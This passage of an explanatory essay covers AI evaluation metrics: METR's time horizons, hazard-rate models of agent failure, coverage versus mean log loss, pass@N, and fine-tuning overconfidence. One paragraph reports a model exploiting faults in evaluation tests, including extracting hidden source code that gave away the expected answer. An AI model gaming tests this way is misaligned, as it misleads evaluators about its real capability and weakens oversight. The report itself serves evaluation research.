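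A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and only partly how often it makes mistakes on those tasks. The constant-risk formula treats both kinds of failure as accumulated error, but lowering an agent's rate of random mistakes won't help it complete a task that requires a skill it lacks.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's newer set of 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily at most other lengths. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the flat range, which includes the 27-minute horizon for Claude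 Opus 4.5, a small error in a measured success rate changes the horizon a lot. METR also had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

### Whether risk changes during a task

In early 2026, Ord gave up constant risk. Gus Hamilton, a blogger, had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which has one more constant:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and 0.37 for people. k was below 1 for every model, so Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

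That conclusion goes beyond the data. As the three kinds of task in the example show, a mixture of tasks with different constant risks looks like falling risk, because the longer tasks that an agent completes are mostly of the safer kinds. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) goes further and proves that whenever METR's fitted curve has a ratio below 0.25, tasks with falling, constant or even rising risk could all have produced exactly the same curve, if their difficulty varied in the right way. Measuring the curve more accurately would therefore not help to choose between these explanations.

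Repeated attempts at the same task might show whether the risk of failure stays constant during the task. If it does, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same risk per minute. The curve for two successes out of two should then be the ordinary success curve shifted toward shorter tasks by a factor of two. The shift is smaller if the risk rises during a task and larger if it falls.

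When Zhao applied this test to METR's published attempts, no model showed clear evidence of falling risk. For the five strongest models in the original data, including Claude Opus 4.5, the curve moved by significantly less than one doubling, which points to rising risk. So Claude Opus 4.5, despite its low ratio, may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, as it would if its errors compounded.

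The evidence for rising risk is fragile, though. On METR's newer set of tasks, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten strongest models showed rising risk. The test also assumes that attempts are independent and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. The curves would look the same if long tasks were harder for AI than their human times suggest. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths, with repeated attempts and deliberately inserted errors, which could separate compounding mistakes from variation in difficulty.

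The choice of curve matters most for work that needs high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, constant risk implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's formula, drawn through the model's two published horizons, implies about 7 seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts 99% horizons at a twentieth of what METR's formula gives. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

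### How far to trust the newest horizons

METR's horizons have grown quickly, but the longest ones are the least certain. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure. By May, the best models were completing so many of the tasks that METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

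Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and models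 did worse on those that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Ordinary work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which mostly come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that in OpenAI's data on real research tasks, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Real tasks involve more choices that no test can check, so an agent gets less warning when it has gone wrong.

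### What horizons reveal about pretraining loss

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same pretraining loss because they started from the same pretrained model. In a single turn, V3 could not reliably add four numbers, while R1 could add more than 100. Post-training and the chance to reason first thus lengthened the horizon at least 25-fold with no change in pretraining loss. METR's agents also differ in their tools and post-training, so we can't attribute the growth in their horizons to falling loss, even if the two have moved together smoothly.

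Sinha and colleagues' comparison of model sizes comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. Within each family, the models did the same task without tools or reasoning, and the larger ones did it correctly for longer. But the study did not report the models' losses. Larger models may also differ from smaller ones in ways that loss doesn't capture, as Liu and colleagues found with their probes, and developers may post-train each size differently.

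Comparing saved versions of a single base model would be cleaner. Researchers could give each version the same brief post-training, have it keep a running total, and compare its error rate per step with its pretraining loss. A 0.03-nat fall in loss would roughly double the horizon if it halved the error rate, but might not change the horizon if it came from better recall of names and dates.

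## Why mean loss can misjudge whether a model will find a correct answer

If a test suite or a proof checker can check answers to a task, a developer can sample N answers from a model and keep one that passes. The chance that at least one of the N is correct is called pass@N. Reinforcement learning also relies on repeated attempts, because it can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. In both cases, success depends on whether the model gives correct answers enough probability to appear in N samples. The mean loss can be low even if the model gives some correct answers almost no probability.

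### Three models with the same average

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the data gives response y to prompt x, and π̂(y|x) for the model's probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the ratio of the two to define the coverage profile:

Cov_N = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

The coverage profile is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the data does, so lower is better. Sequence-level KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of the log of the ratio between the data's probability and the model's.

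Suppose each question has one right answer, which the data always gives. The ratio is then 1 divided by the model's probability of the right answer. An answer counts as out of reach if its ratio is at least N. The three models in the table all have a KL divergence of 0.5 nats per answer.

| Where the model loses | Probability of the right answer there | Out of reach, N = 16 | Out of reach, N = 200 | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@200 |
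|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats on every answer | 61% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 nats on a tenth of answers | 0.7% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 91% | 97% |
| 50 nats on a hundredth of answers | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1% | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The three models have identical mean losses, so mean loss can't be used to predict how they rank at a given number of attempts. The first model is the worst of the three with one attempt and the best with 16. The second overtakes the third only after about 340 attempts.

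Chen, Huang and colleagues prove a general link between coverage and success. Suppose a perfect checker picks the best of the model's answers, and at most half of the responses a task needs are out of reach at some level M. With at least 2M·log(1/ε) samples, the model's success rate falls short of the rate those responses would achieve by at most Cov_M + ε. For M = 16 and ε = 1%, that takes 148 samples. Conversely, there is always some task on which the success rate with N samples falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. A model can still do well on a particular task if the task doesn't need the responses the model misses.

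### What a low average guarantees

A response that the model makes N times too unlikely contributes log N nats before averaging, so a model with a low average can't have many of them. For N above e, Chen, Huang and colleagues give the limit

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

The e allows for responses that are more likely under the model than in the data, which lower the average. At 0.5 nats, the limit is 28% for N = 16 and 12% for N = 200. The models in the table do much better than this limit, but for some pairs of distributions it is nearly exact.

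The same formula gives a rough number of samples that is enough to leave at most a share ε of responses out of reach:

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

For a divergence of 0.5 nats, the formula gives about 150 samples at ε = 10% and 22,000 at ε = 5%. But at 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 5 nats, and for ε = 10% the formula gives 5 × 10²¹ samples. At 1,000 tokens it gives e^500. Chen, Huang and colleagues also prove that even in a very simple family of models, the divergence can grow in proportion to length whichever model is chosen from the family.

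Models solve long problems in far fewer attempts than this, so the formula must be too pessimistic. To see how, suppose a response is 1 with a probability of 0.1% and otherwise 0, and a model learns the two frequencies by counting 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that all 500 are 0, in which case the model gives 1 a probability of zero. Its loss on the next 1 and its KL divergence are then both infinite, but only 0.1% of responses are out of reach, however large N is. With 50,000 examples, the model's estimate would almost certainly be at least half the true frequency, and nothing would be out of reach for any N above 2.

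### Lower loss with fewer solved problems

Measuring coverage exactly requires knowing the data's true probabilities, so Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 on artificial networks of numbered nodes. The prompt listed the connections in a network, and the model had to write a path from start to finish. The path crossed eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. In two of these layers, two nodes led onward, and in the other six only one did, so each network had four valid paths.

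The training data included only one of the four. A rule based on odd and even numbers chose it in 90% of the networks, and the opposite rule chose it in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn.

The model first trained on an equal mixture of these two kinds of network and a third. As it then trained on the 90/10 mixture, its KL divergence kept falling, but its coverage improved at first and then got worse, because gains on the common kind of network came at the expense of the rarer kind. For small N, KL divergence predicted pass@N about as well as coverage did, but for large N coverage predicted it better.

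A simplified calculation shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between two paths, one for each rule that might apply.

| Probability of the common rule's path | KL divergence, nats | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has less than half the divergence of the first and does better with one attempt, but it solves fewer problems with eight. It is also perfectly calibrated, since the common rule applies 90% of the time. Log loss rewards exactly these probabilities, so the lower pass@8 is not a sign of faulty training.

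A second experiment varied the length of the path, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. About 94% of the networks were easy, and 5% were hard, meaning they followed a rule that the model could not learn from the examples it had. After training, KL divergence grew in proportion to length, but coverage stayed the same. A model that guesses at every fork in a hard network loses 0.69 nats each time. The shortest networks have four forks and the longest have 12, so the hard networks add 0.14 nats to the mean at the shortest length and 0.42 at the longest, although they make up 5% of the total at both lengths.

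However, the researchers fixed that share at 5%. On real tasks, longer problems also give a model more chances to go wrong, so the share of problems out of its reach may well rise with length. The experiment shows that divergence can grow while coverage stays constant, but not that this is typical.

### Why training on log loss can still work

The main theorem of Chen, Huang and colleagues concerns the model with the lowest training loss among a set of candidates. For any N of at least 8, its coverage profile is at most, ignoring constants,

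F/log N + C

F and C measure how many candidates differ noticeably, relative to the number of training examples. F counts candidates whose log probabilities differ even slightly, while C counts only those that differ by order log N. Both shrink as the training data grows. Neither depends directly on response length, although longer responses can make more candidates distinguishable. In a simple linear model with few parameters, this effect grows only logarithmically with length.

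The proof counts missed responses, meaning those the model makes at least N times too unlikely. If a model missed many of the data's responses, some of them would appear in the training set, and each would add at least log N nats to its loss compared with the true distribution. That model therefore can't have the lowest training loss if the true distribution is one of the candidates. Each miss counts once, whether it adds 5 nats or 5,000, so a few enormous losses can distort the mean without affecting the guarantee.

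The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- One of the candidates matches the data distribution exactly.
- Training finds the candidate with the lowest training loss.
- The examples are independent pairs of prompts and responses, and later tasks use the same mix of prompts.
- For the guarantee to help with a task, the data must contain good answers to it. If the data is right 10% of the time, a share of responses out of reach can cause up to ten times that share of failures.

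Real language models almost certainly don't satisfy the first assumption, which also appears in the theorem of Foster and colleagues. Chen, Huang and colleagues constructed a case with two candidate models, neither of them exact. One leaves no answer out of reach, but training has at least a 25% chance of choosing the other. Rohatgi and colleagues found similar failures.

The second assumption is also doubtful. In a linear model trained by ordinary gradient descent, coverage can get worse in proportion to length. Dividing each update by roughly its own size removes this dependence. Adam, a widely used training method, does something similar for each parameter, but the researchers only speculate that it has the same benefit. In their analysis of linear models with very many parameters, the data required depends on how much uncertainty the text contains. That could be far less than the text's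 length suggests if only a few tokens have more than one plausible option.

If these conditions roughly hold, log loss can be a good training objective even though its final value is a poor predictor of whether a model will find a correct answer. Two models may solve the same problems in 100 attempts even if their losses on whole responses differ by several nats, and two models with equal losses may solve different problems.

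The coverage profile also has a weakness, because it depends on the exact wording of a response. The hypothetical model that makes no mistakes but overuses some synonyms gives almost every 1,000-token human text a probability more than 200 times too low, so its coverage profile is close to 100%, the worst possible value. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest measuring coverage on final answers alone, which never gives a higher value and can give a much lower one.

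### Choosing a saved version without knowing the truth

Developers can't calculate the coverage profile of a model trained on human text, so Chen, Huang and colleagues propose comparing saved versions of a model with one another:

1. Collect responses that the models did not train on.
2. For each pair of versions, count how often the second gives a response at least N times the probability that the first does.
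3. Score each version by its worst result against any rival.
4. Choose the version with the lowest score.

If one version's worst result is 2% and another's is 7%, the method chooses the first. In theory, the chosen version's coverage is nearly as good as the best candidate's, though at a larger N. In the network experiment, the method picked versions with better pass@N than the version with the lowest KL divergence. The method can't detect an answer that all the versions miss, because no other version gives that answer a higher probability.

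Developers who have a checker can sample many answers instead. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@K at large K as its practical measure of coverage. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k as one way to measure which full solutions a base model can reach, but doesn't equate the two. One reason not to equate them is that a model can get a short answer right by luck without having a solution.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model too confident

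The clearest evidence from a full-sized language model comes from fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 500 others. The model had to give each answer without writing out any steps.

| Passes over the training problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
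|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With more training, the model became more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in several thousand attempts. The 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

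They attribute it to overconfidence. As training continued, the model gave its most likely answer more and more probability, but many of these answers were wrong, and further samples mostly repeated them. For example, a model that gives 100% probability to the right answer on one problem and to a wrong answer on another scores 50% regardless of the number of attempts. A model that gives the right answer to each problem a probability of 10% scores 10% with one attempt and 88% with 20. Near the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest problems was already making results with 256 attempts worse.

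Chen, Raventós and colleagues therefore changed the loss on an answer with probability p from −log p to

−log[1 − (1 − p)^N]

This training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the correct answer appears at least once in N samples. With N = 256, an answer with a probability of 5% is almost certain to appear, so training stops raising its probability and focuses on answers the model would still miss. Each version did best when the N used in training was close to the number of attempts in the test.

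They also adapted the method to formal proofs, where it limits confidence at each step. On MiniF2F, a collection of theorems, the model with ordinary training proved 37.4% of the theorems, and the model with the best single setting proved 39.5%. Five models with different settings together proved 43.6%, while the ordinary model proved 39.5% when given the same number of attempts.

The decline was much smaller when the model was trained on worked solutions. Between the third and fifth training passes, pass@64 fell from 61.7% to 60.9%, which could be chance, while pass@1 rose from 9.0% to 9.9%. Most current models reason before answering, so the large decline in the table may have little relevance to them.

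Chen, Huang and colleagues cite this work as evidence about pretraining, but its experiments involved fine-tuning pretrained models. Training on the same problems several times can also raise the loss on new ones. The table therefore shows that more training on cross-entropy can reduce pass@N, but not that pass@N can fall while the loss on new text also falls.

### When a base model is ready for post-training

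If we can't tell from the loss which answers a model will find, the loss is also an uncertain guide to when to stop pretraining. Yizhou Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that a low loss is necessary for good performance but may not be sufficient. He describes reducible loss as the sum of three terms, one that shrinks as a model gets wider, one as it gets deeper and one as it trains for longer, so models can reach the same loss in different ways. He suggests that a wider model might be better at knowledge and a deeper one at reasoning.

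Liu's fit to the data behind the 2022 scaling law shows how little we might learn about this from the loss. For a fixed number of parameters, the best ratio of width to depth is about 70, but any ratio from 30 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. The deepest model in that range has 3.3 times as many layers as the shallowest. Liu doesn't test whether such models differ in reasoning, but the sparse models were better at recall than at reasoning, so it is plausible that architecture affects the two abilities differently.

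He also proposes that pretraining could stop at a critical loss, where a model's text stays coherent for long enough that post-training could teach it to check and correct itself. He offers this as a hypothesis and gives no value for the critical loss.

A more direct criterion than mean loss, based on coverage, is whether a model already produces correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to find them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewarding models only when they produced a particular quotation. Before training, Qwen2-7B produced it in about 3.5% of samples, and it learned the behaviour after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size and generation, so the starting probability may not be the only reason for the different results.

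*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved during pretraining. Versions with a higher pass@k before this training generally had a higher pass@k after it. On GSM8K, applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained versions raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. A base model's initial pass@32 therefore isn't a fixed limit on what it can learn.

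These experiments support the link between a model's initial chance of success and the results of post-training. They don't separate the effect of that chance from the effect of loss, because versions saved later in pretraining usually have lower loss and higher pass@k. Researchers have measured the coverage profile only in small transformers on artificial networks, where they knew the true probabilities.
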